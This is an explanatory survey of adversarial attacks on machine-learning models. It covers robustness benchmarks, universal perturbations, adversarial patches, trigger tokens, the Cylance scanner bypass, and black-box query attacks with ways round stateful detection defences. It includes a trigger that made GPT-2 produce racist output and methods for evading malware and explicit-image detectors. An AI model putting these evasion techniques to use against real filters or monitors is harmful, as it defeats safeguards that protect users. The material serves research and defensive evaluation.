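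For the toy filter, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change within ε lowers a spam message's score by 4.5ε, where 4.5 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 0.2, this lowers the example message's score from 2 to 1.1 and raises its loss from 0.13 to 0.29. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights on features that help only slightly with ordinary mail, since an attacker can also change those features to lower the score. The filter then loses whatever accuracy they provided. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that image classifiers involve a similar trade-off.

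Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack first made such training fast enough to be practical. It cut the error rate on fast-gradient-sign images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way resisted only that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD worked better if the network was large enough, but small networks trained against it assigned every image to the same class.

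The CIFAR-10 network described above was 95.2% accurate on unaltered images after normal training, but only 87.3% accurate after adversarial training. Papers usually report this second number, called clean accuracy, without the first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with normally trained ones, almost always of the same or a similar design. The defended models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) at 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes). About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss falls to 14 points on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly to 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

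### How AutoAttack combines attacks

By 2020, many defences that looked strong when published had failed under better attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed part of this on how researchers used PGD. PGD's step size has to suit the model, and a bad choice makes the model look robust. The usual loss function can also give misleading results.

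Multiplying the toy filter's weights and constant by 100 doesn't change any decision, but the message that scored 2 now scores 200. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e^*s*), which falls from 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it leaves the message unchanged and the test records a perfect defence. This is one form of gradient masking, where the gradient stops being useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

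AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's replacement, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **PGD with an automatic step size, on the usual loss.** The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
- **The same search on a loss that ignores scale.** This loss divides the gap between the right class and a wrong one by another gap between scores, so multiplying every score by 100 makes no difference. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
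- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest successful change, again for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack.** This one uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This matters because different attacks fail on different models. One CIFAR-10 model classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, and FAB didn't lower that figure. The two versions of PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. Combining the four lowered it to 18.50%, because the other attacks succeeded on some images that Square Attack missed. The paper that introduced the model had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

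Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. One model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost only 3 points and ended at 44.04%, so their confidence in PGD was roughly justified for their own model but not for many later ones. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest attack possible. It is still the usual standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

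### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The organisers run the attack on each submitted model themselves (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Each list covers one dataset, one norm and one budget. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the organisers also publish the lower accuracy.

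The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that involve randomness and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. These designs tend to stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for the specific defence. Excluding them makes the scores more comparable, but the leaderboard then doesn't cover every kind of defence.

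In the 2020 version of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a normally trained CIFAR-10 model had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best defended model had 65.87%. Bunzel's paper from July 2026 gives these as the best results on RobustBench:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
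| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models and the newest leaderboard entries date from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The two figures are hard to compare because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget.

Robust accuracy also counts images as failures if the model gets them wrong without any attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best model fails on 24.7% of all images under attack, but it misclassifies 6.4% of all images when they are unaltered. The attack causes the remaining failures, so its success rate is 18.3% of all images, or 19.6% of those that the model first classified correctly.

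Small differences in scores between papers may come from how the models were tested. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and used only a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's for the same models. A new defence that leads by half a point under a different procedure might not lead if all the defences were tested the same way.

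### Limits of a robust accuracy figure

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an adversarial example may exist even when every attack fails to find one. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, so a better attack can lower the measured figure but never raise it. Calculating the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to Croce and colleagues, which makes it impractical for large models.

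Mądry and colleagues give an example of how far off the bound can be. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy on images whose pixels could each change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it tested only the fast gradient sign method. Changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same plain grey square. No classifier can tell ten classes apart from identical grey squares, so the attack must have been too weak.

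Certification proves that no change within the budget can alter the answer for a certain share of images, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. This is often far below the upper bound found by attacks, but the two were close for one handwritten-digit model in Croce and Hein's tests. AutoAttack showed that the model's robust accuracy was at most 93.96%, and a proof showed that it was at least 93.32%.

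Even an exact figure for robust accuracy would hold only for the perturbation budget it was measured at. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), CIFAR-10 models trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Accuracy can also drop sharply, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' digit network just past the budget it was trained for.

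The same goes for the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten defended CIFAR-10 models under several norms and took the worst result. On average, robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower than under a single norm. An attacker who isn't bound by the leaderboard's rules can choose the kind of change the model handles worst.

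## How can one change fool a model on many inputs?

The white-box attacks described so far need a new search for every input, but a functional attack, in NIST's sense, needs only one. The attacker optimises a change over a sample of inputs and then applies it to inputs outside that sample. Finding the change may require full access to a model, but reusing it does not, so one person can find the change and publish it for others to use.

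### One noise pattern for most photos

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern *v* that stays within a perturbation budget and changes a network's answer on at least a set share of natural photos, such as 80%. The attacker can't check every photo in the world, so the algorithm works through a sample:

1. Start with *v* = 0.
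2. Add *v* to the next image in the sample. If that already changes the model's answer, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary, and add it to *v*.
4. If *v* is now over the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed pattern.
5. Keep going through the sample until *v* changes the answer on a large enough share of it.

The toy filter's three blocked messages score 2, 0.8 and 5, and the L2 budget is 1. We again assume that the sender can change every feature by fractions. The gradient (2, 1, −1.5) has length 2.69, so a change in the opposite direction lowers the score by 2.69 per unit of length. The first message needs a change of length 0.74 to get through. The same change lets the second message through, so the algorithm skips it. The third message still scores 3 and needs a further 1.11, which brings the total length to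 1.86. Projection shortens the change to 1. The final pattern lowers every score by 2.69, so the first two messages get through and the third stays blocked at 2.31.

A shared change works on this filter because its boundary is flat, so the shortest way across it has the same direction for every message. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the shortest direction can vary between photos, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that these directions overlap a great deal. For one network, a random pattern of L2 length 2,000 changed the answer on 10% of images. A random pattern of the same length built from only the 100 most common directions changed it on nearly 38%, and the algorithm's pattern changed it on 85%.

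The main test covered six ImageNet networks and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each network, the researchers optimised one pattern on 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. The pattern changed the answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. These rates were at most two percentage points lower than on the training images. The researchers also optimised a pattern for one network on only 500 images, fewer than one per class, and it changed the answer on more than 30% of new images.

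These figures are fooling rates, the share of images whose label changes. An image the network already misclassified still counts if its label changes, even to the correct one. A fooling rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean a robust accuracy of 20%. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports a distortion of about 4% and says that people can often see the pattern.

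Going through the sample in a different order gives a different pattern, so the network's owner can't remove the weakness by training against a single pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on photos carrying patterns from a pool of ten, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and was 80.0% after a second round of retraining. Testing only on the ten old patterns would probably have made the defence look better.

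*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a later method that computes a universal pattern without using any images from the dataset.

### A sticker for any scene

Someone who can't edit the image file can't add noise to every pixel. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small part of the image instead, and let that part look like anything at all. Their patch *p* solves this problem:

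maximise over *p* the average over *x*, *t* and *l* of log P(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))

*A* applies a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch and pastes it into image *x* at location *l*, and *ŷ* is the attacker's target class. During optimisation, the program repeatedly samples random photos, positions, angles and sizes, and adjusts the patch to make the target class more likely. A patch that works only in one corner, or only on a plain background, does poorly on average.

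Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target class and ran four tests. First, they optimised one patch against five ImageNet models and tested it on the same five. Second, they optimised patches against a single model and tested them on that model. Third, they optimised patches against four models and tested them on the fifth. Fourth, as a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. They used 400 test images for each patch size, enough to measure a success rate of about 50% to within about five percentage points.

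The optimised patches worked far better than the real toaster. But a patch had to be much larger to fool a held-out model reliably than to cause any wrong label on one known image. In a physical demonstration, a model labelled a photo of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed patch lay on the table. A phone app not used to optimise the patch was harder to fool, and the patch had some effect only when it filled a large share of the picture.

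Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits how classifiers learn. A photo may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than anything in a normal scene. They therefore expected a system that labels each object separately to report a toaster but still recognise the other objects.

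A finished patch works on new images, so testers can share it. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is a benchmark of patches optimised against several models for use on other images and models.

### Trigger words

Text is harder to optimise because an attacker can't make a word 1% different. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of words or word fragments, called triggers, that cause a chosen answer when someone adds them to any input. A language model converts each token (a word or fragment) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the". For each position, it looks for the vocabulary entry *e*′ that should lower the attacker's loss most:

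minimise (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*L*

*e* is the embedding of the current token, and ∇*L* is the gradient averaged over a batch of inputs. The formula only estimates the effect of a swap, so the program measures the actual loss for the few candidates with the best estimates and keeps those that perform best.

For film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, because adding "amazing" to a bad review could change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

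They had less protection against this problem in a second task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to at most 0.5% in all three models tested. But "nobody" arguably changes what the sentence means. The word "championship" is better evidence because it doesn't turn a sentence into its opposite but still left accuracy below 1%.

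These triggers work because of accidental patterns in the training data. The people who wrote the example sentences used certain words mostly in contradictions. "Nobody" topped the list of these words, and Wallace and colleagues could get almost the same effect without gradients by picking words from that list. "TV" alone cut one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to 1.45%. Lowd and Meek's spammers used a similar method when they padded messages with words that are rare in spam.

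The same search works on models that generate text. Wallace and colleagues optimised a six-token trigger on only thirty example statements, without any user messages, and it made 63 of 100 outputs from the smallest GPT-2 model explicitly racist.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that people can easily spot triggers like these because they make no sense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense to a search that replaces one token at a time, and describes later work that generates the trigger as a whole.

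### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a single addition that got most malware past Cylance's commercial virus scanner. The scanner used a neural network to score programs from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers reverse-engineered the scanner and found that it converted each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in the file. An attacker can add strings to a program without affecting how it runs.

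The researchers still had to find strings that the scanner treated as harmless. The scanner had a short list of exceptions for families of programs, apparently to correct earlier mistakes, and one entry was the game *Rocket League*. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to accept the game and had made it give too much weight to the game's strings. They copied about 5 MB of strings from the game and appended them to Mimikatz, a hacking tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999. They cut the addition to 60 KB by keeping only the strings that the model recognised.

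This addition got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the scanner. On a larger set of 384 malicious files, the researchers appended the strings several times, and 88.54% of the files got past. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and says Cylance's own tests found 50%. According to SC Media, Cylance also disputed the name "universal bypass". The bypass didn't work on every file, but an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could have used it on whatever malware they had.

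This has the effect of a functional attack, since the same strings disguise many files. It fits NIST's definition only loosely, because the researchers found the strings by reading code and making a good guess rather than by optimising them over a sample of malware.

Within days, Cylance released a patch that removed the most easily manipulated features, added checks for tampering and changed the model so that a few features couldn't outweigh the rest. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave room for other attacks. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The problem also extends beyond models that judge whether a file is malicious. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues,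 2025) examines how attacks on the model Gmail uses to identify file types can get past its whole malware detection system.

### Testing a shared change

A shared change can overfit its sample, as a model can overfit its training data. A trigger that works on the 50 reviews used to find it may depend on something those reviews happen to have in common. Testers therefore follow roughly this procedure:

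1. Split the inputs into an optimisation set and a test set.
2. Make every choice on the optimisation set, including the trigger's length or the patch's shape.
3. Measure success on both sets. A large gap means that the change has overfitted.
4. Try the finished change on models that played no part in the search.
5. Run a control, such as random noise of the same size, to show how much the optimisation adds.

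The four attacks above follow this procedure to different degrees:

| Attack | Optimised on | Success on new inputs | Success on other models | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern for the VGG-19 network | 10,000 photos | 77.8% of 50,000 photos | 53.6% to 73.5% on five networks | Random noise, about 10% on another network |
| Toaster patch | Photos with random placement | Depends on patch size, 400 photos each | Tested on one held-out model, needs a large patch | Picture of a toaster, much less effective |
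| Trigger for "where" questions | 2,000 questions of various types | 46.7% of 478 questions | 5.9% to 9.4% on three models | Target answer alone, much less effective |
| Cylance strings | No sample, found by reverse engineering | 88.54% of 384 files | Not tested | None |

The trigger in the table comes from a third experiment by Wallace and colleagues, on models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Adding the trigger to the paragraph made the model answer "new york" to nearly half of the "where" questions. The trigger worked much less often on other models. Optimising it against two copies of the original model, trained from different random starts, lowered its success on the original from 46.7% to 42.9%. Its success rose from 5.9% to 30.7% on one of the other models and fell from 9.4% to 8.4% on another.

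The paper's best-known result, given in its abstract, is that 72% of "why" questions got the attacker's answer. The original trigger worked on 31.6% of these questions on the model it was made for and 49.7% on a different one. The researchers then queried that second model while deleting tokens from the trigger, and kept the version that worked best, which reached 72.9%. This is a fair measure of what an attacker with query access can do, but 49.7% is the better figure for how well a trigger transfers to a model the attacker has never queried. Similarly, Skylight Cyber appears to have decided to repeat the strings after seeing the first results on the 384 files, so the success rate on fresh files might be a little lower.

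"Other models" often means models with the same training data. All the networks in the noise and patch experiments were trained on ImageNet, and Wallace and colleagues note that they attacked only models trained on the same dataset. The patch did poorly on the phone app, which was a more independent test. Testing on new inputs from the same collection likewise doesn't show how a change would work on pictures or text from elsewhere.

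Vision-language models, which take both a picture and a text prompt, make this testing harder. A noise pattern that works with one prompt may fail with another, so testers need to hold out prompts as well as pictures. They also have to define success, because the model answers in free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Vassilev and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether combining images and text protects a model. Some papers report that it gives some protection, and others that attackers can defeat it by altering both at once. In 2025 they still listed testing such models as an open challenge.

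### One function for every pixel

In Laidlaw and Feizi's functional threat model, one function *f* changes every feature of an input. Their image attack based on this model, ReColorAdv, treats each pixel as a point in a three-dimensional colour space and uses *f* to map each colour to a new one.

The attack stores *f* as a grid. With ordinary red, green and blue values, the grid has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 points, each with its own replacement colour. A colour between grid points becomes a weighted average of the replacement colours at the eight surrounding points (trilinear interpolation). In one dimension, if 0.4 becomes 0.44 and 0.5 becomes 0.52, then 0.425, a quarter of the way from 0.4 to 0.5, becomes 0.46.

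A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a grid this fine could recolour many of them almost independently. The limits on size and smoothness prevent this. For grid colours *g* and *h* that are neighbours, and for each of the three colour components *i*:

size: |*f*(*g*)ᵢ − *g*ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

smoothness: ‖(*f*(*g*) − *g*) − (*f*(*h*) − *h*)‖₂ ≤ ε_smooth

The size limit is 0.1 for red, green and blue values, which is about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale and three times the usual limit of 8. The smoothness limit restricts the difference between the movements of two neighbouring colours. If one moves by 0.05 and the other by 0.04 in the same direction, the difference is 0.01. If they move by 0.05 in opposite directions, the difference is 0.10.

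The size limit is easy to enforce by clipping, but the smoothness limit isn't, so Laidlaw and Feizi replace it with a penalty in the loss:

minimise over *f*: max(*Z*ᵣ − *Z*ₒ, 0) + λ · Σ ‖(*f*(*g*) − *g*) − (*f*(*h*) − *h*)‖₂

*Z*ᵣ is the network's raw score for the right class and *Z*ₒ is the highest score among the other classes. The paper prints these two in the opposite order, but minimising that version would favour the right class. The sum covers all pairs of neighbouring grid points, and λ is 0.05. PGD solves the problem for one image at a time, so the result needn't be a functional attack in NIST's sense.

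Laidlaw and Feizi also combined recolouring with ordinary noise, which allows changes that neither method allows alone. For example, if the attacker may brighten or darken a whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel separately by up to 0.03, two pixels that both have the value 0.8 can become 0.91 and 0.88.

The general proof uses darkening instead, so no pixel exceeds the maximum of 1. Darkening the same two pixels from 0.8 to 0.72 and then adding 0.03 to the first gives (0.75, 0.72). Changing each pixel separately by at most 0.03 can't take the second below 0.77. Scaling alone can bring the second pixel to 0.72 only by multiplying both by 0.9, which makes the first pixel 0.72 too. This argument works for any image with at least one pixel brighter than the noise limit divided by the scaling limit, here 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. Some darker images are vulnerable too. For example, brightening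 two pixels of 0.2 and adding noise can give (0.25, 0.22), which neither method can produce alone.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small network, ResNet-32, except for TRADES training, which used a WideResNet. Laidlaw and Feizi also used a third attack, StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly. They recoloured images in CIELUV, a colour space that matches human vision more closely than red, green and blue. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

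| Training | No attack | Noise, 8/255 | Recolouring | Recolouring and noise | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against noise | 84.8 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Against all three attacks | 88.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES, a method designed for noise | 84.4 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

Recolouring alone was a weaker attack than ordinary noise on the normally trained network, cutting its accuracy to 3.0% while noise cut it to zero. Recolouring matters more against networks that have learned to resist noise. The TRADES network, for example, kept 53.6% accuracy under noise and 59.2% under recolouring, but only 22.0% when the attacker used both. Converting every image to black and white didn't protect an undefended network, whose accuracy still fell to 4.1% under recolouring.

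The network trained against the same three attacks it then faced kept only 3.6% accuracy, which Laidlaw and Feizi call the lowest they know of after adversarial training of this kind. This may be partly because the training worked badly. The network also had only 7.3% accuracy against noise alone, compared with 30.6% for the network trained only on noise. The TRADES network did better against all three attacks together, although its training was designed for noise alone. Its different architecture may account for part of the gap.

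## How is a deployed model tested through its interface alone?

People who test a commercial model rarely have a copy of it, so they can send it inputs and read its answers but can't calculate its gradients. That leaves three kinds of attack, which differ in what the interface has to return. A transfer attack is developed on a substitute model and needs nothing from the target until the final attempt. A score-based attack needs the target's confidence scores, and a decision-based attack needs only its final answers.

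### Transfer from a substitute model

The attacker trains a substitute model on inputs like those the target handles, uses any white-box method to find an adversarial example for the substitute, and sends that example to the target. The attacker can supply the training labels or get them by querying the target.

A spammer's substitute for the toy filter might have the score 2*a* + *b* − 3*c* − 1, which gives office words twice their real weight. Adding one office word takes the message (1, 1, 0) to −1 on the substitute but only to 0.5 on the real filter, which blocks it. With two added words, the message would pass both. An attacker who can't check each attempt therefore has a reason to go well past the substitute's boundary. Adding more office words wouldn't help, though, if the real filter ignored them.

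Vassilev and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to work out how to get past the original. They say attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. They cite a study that found that whether an attack transfers depends mainly on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Shared non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues describe them, would also make attacks transfer.

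Attacks transfer less well when the substitute is less like the deployed model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which transfer fell substantially when the models differed in training data source, architecture or class balance. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, two common designs for image models. Attacking several different substitutes at once reduces this loss of transfer.

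### Searching with scores

If the interface returns scores, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of calculating it. They raise one feature by a small amount *h* and see how far the score moves:

slope for feature *i* ≈ (*s*(*x* with feature *i* raised by *h*) − *s*(*x*)) / *h*

Raising *c* from 0 to 0.1 in the message (1, 1, 0) lowers the toy filter's score from 2 to 1.85. The slope is −0.15/0.1 = −1.5, which is the weight of *c*. This method, called finite differences, gives the whole gradient in four queries, one for the original message and one for each feature. It is far too slow for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values and would take 150,529 queries for a single step.

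Natural evolution strategies (NES), a faster version, changes all the features at once in *n* random directions *u*ᵢ:

∇*L* ≈ (1/σ*n*) · Σ *L*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) · *u*ᵢ

Here σ sets the size of the changes. Directions that raise the loss more get more weight, so the average points roughly in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker then takes a step that way, as in PGD. A rough estimate is often enough. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs right for the largest 20 to 30% of the gradient's entries can give success rates above 70%.

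Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, picks a random square in the image and shifts the pixel values inside it up or down by the maximum amount allowed. It keeps the changes that raise the loss, and the squares get smaller as the search goes on.

Both methods depend on seeing small differences in the score. OpenAI's moderation service returns a numerical score for each category of harm, while Google's SafeSearch gives only a likelihood on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If the toy filter rounded its score to a whole number, raising *c* by 0.1 would not change the reported score. Raising it by 2 would still lower the score from 2 to −1 and give the right slope. Coarse scores therefore make the search harder but don't necessarily prevent it.

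### Searching with answers alone

A decision-based attack usually starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, such as a photo of something else, and makes it more like the original input while keeping that answer.

The Boundary Attack, the first of these methods, does this by trial and error. It takes a small random step sideways, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model still gives the answer the attacker wants. If too many attempts fail, it takes smaller steps. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the original version took over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

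HopSkipJump makes better use of each answer:

1. Run a binary search between the original and the current input to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. Nudge that point in many random directions and record which nudges get the wanted answer.
3. Average the directions, counting the successful ones as positive and the others as negative.
4. Step in the resulting direction, halving the step until the answer is the wanted one, and return to the first step.

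For the toy filter, the search might start between (1, 1, 0), which the filter blocks, and (1, 1, 4), which it passes. The filter passes *c* = 2, blocks 1, passes 1.5 and blocks 1.25, so after four queries the attacker knows the boundary lies between 1.25 and 1.5. The exact boundary is 4/3.

At that point, suppose the attacker tries all eight combinations of moving the three features up or down by 0.1. The filter passes four of the eight versions. The average from step 3 is (−0.05, −0.05, +0.05), so the attacker should lower *a* and *b* and raise *c*. The average doesn't yet show that *a* matters twice as much as *b*, but random nudges in other directions would.

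### What a query costs

Vassilev and colleagues write that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, citing one paper. The number needed depends heavily on the method and the model. Liu and colleagues tested several decision-based attacks on 200 ImageNet photos, allowing up to 1,000 queries per photo and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Against an ordinary network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% of the photos, an attack called RayS on 89.5%, and their own method, DPAttack, on up to 97.5%. Against an adversarially trained network, no method succeeded on more than 50.5%.

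The total also leaves out how a security system reacts. Suppose a website closes an account after five blocked uploads. An attack that makes 1,000 queries, 400 of them blocked, uses up 400/5 = 80 accounts to produce one adversarial example. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count blocked queries separately:

cost = *Q*(total) · *c*₀ + *Q*(blocked) · *c*(blocked)

*Q* is a number of queries, *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*(blocked) is the extra cost of a blocked one. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and a new account costs a dollar, the attack above costs $1 in queries and $80 in accounts. An attack with 3,000 queries and only 50 blocks would cost $3 in queries and $10 in accounts. A functional attack, in NIST's sense, could also spread the cost over every input the finished change works on.

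Debenedetti and colleagues measured existing attacks on an ImageNet network, treating an image as blocked while the network still gave it its original label. At least half of the queries were blocked in every case:

| Attack | Median change reached | Total queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
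| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Their remedy comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. An attacker can likewise start on the side of the boundary where queries pass and move toward it in small steps. In the toy example, the binary search took four queries, and the filter blocked two of them. Lowering *c* from 4 in steps of 0.25 takes eleven queries to reach the same precision, but the filter blocks only the last one.

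With 10,000 possible positions, a binary search takes about 14 queries, roughly half of them blocked. A step-by-step search takes up to 10,000 queries with one block. A compromise is to search in up to 100 large steps and then up to 100 small ones, which takes at most 200 queries and two blocks.

The trade worked well for RayS, where it cut blocked queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and raised the number of other queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. For attacks measured by the L2 norm, the best version cut blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed hundreds of times more queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues think such attacks are probably impractical, even though they estimate from the rules of Facebook and Twitter that a blocked query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for the attacker as one that passes. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts the search to any such ratio and reports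 better results than these attacks.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a commercial detector of sexual images on 200 photos. Ordinary RayS made 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The modified version made 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79. Under Meta's rules at the time, seven violations led to a one-day restriction, so they estimated that the ordinary attack would need 25 accounts and the modified one 12. These are rough conversions, because the detector itself didn't restrict anyone and an attacker could wait out a one-day restriction.

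### Detecting the search

Search attacks send many nearly identical inputs, which a defender can look for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a record of past queries. Their defence turns each image into a list of numbers, measures its average distance from the 50 most similar queries made by the same account, and bans the account if that distance is too small. An attacker can get around this by spreading the queries over several accounts. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that such defences assume both that the operator can link queries to one person and that attackers hardly cooperate.

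Blacklight, a later defence, keeps a single record of all users' queries. It rounds the pixel values, converts segments of the image into short codes and rejects a query that shares too many codes with an earlier one. None of the attacks its designers tried succeeded. The operator clears the record about once a day, but the designers estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for this each time.

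Chen and colleagues had already suggested getting around such defences with query blinding, in which the attacker slightly rotates, shifts or zooms each query so that it looks new. Larger changes hide the pattern better but make the answers less useful. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that blinding mostly failed against Blacklight and three other defences.

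Feng and colleagues then used the defence's rejections as information. Their attack first tries changes of different sizes to learn how much two queries must differ to avoid rejection, then uses the smallest size that usually gets through. If the defence still rejects a query, the attack draws a new random one. They added this method to six existing attacks and ran each on 100 samples, with up to 100,000 queries per sample. On ImageNet photos protected by Blacklight, the success rate of NES rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. HopSkipJump reached only 50%, but every defence failed against at least one adapted attack, with success rates of about 99% or more. They estimated that the extra queries cost $1 to $18. This excludes the cost of closed accounts, so a site with strict account rules could still make the attack expensive.

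DPAttack needs less effort. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to its queries, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and 43% of them succeeded within 100 queries.

Stricter detection causes more false alarms, because ordinary users also send similar inputs, for example when they upload several shots of the same scene. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given rate of false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the evasions to comparing queries one pair at a time.

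Some newer defences have better reported results. On one set of Android malware, *MalProtect* (2023) let at most about 18% of attacks through, while three earlier defences of this type let through more than 60% in most cases. Blacklight's early results looked even better, but they did not hold against an attack later designed for it. None of these defences can detect a transfer attack that sends the target only one finished input.

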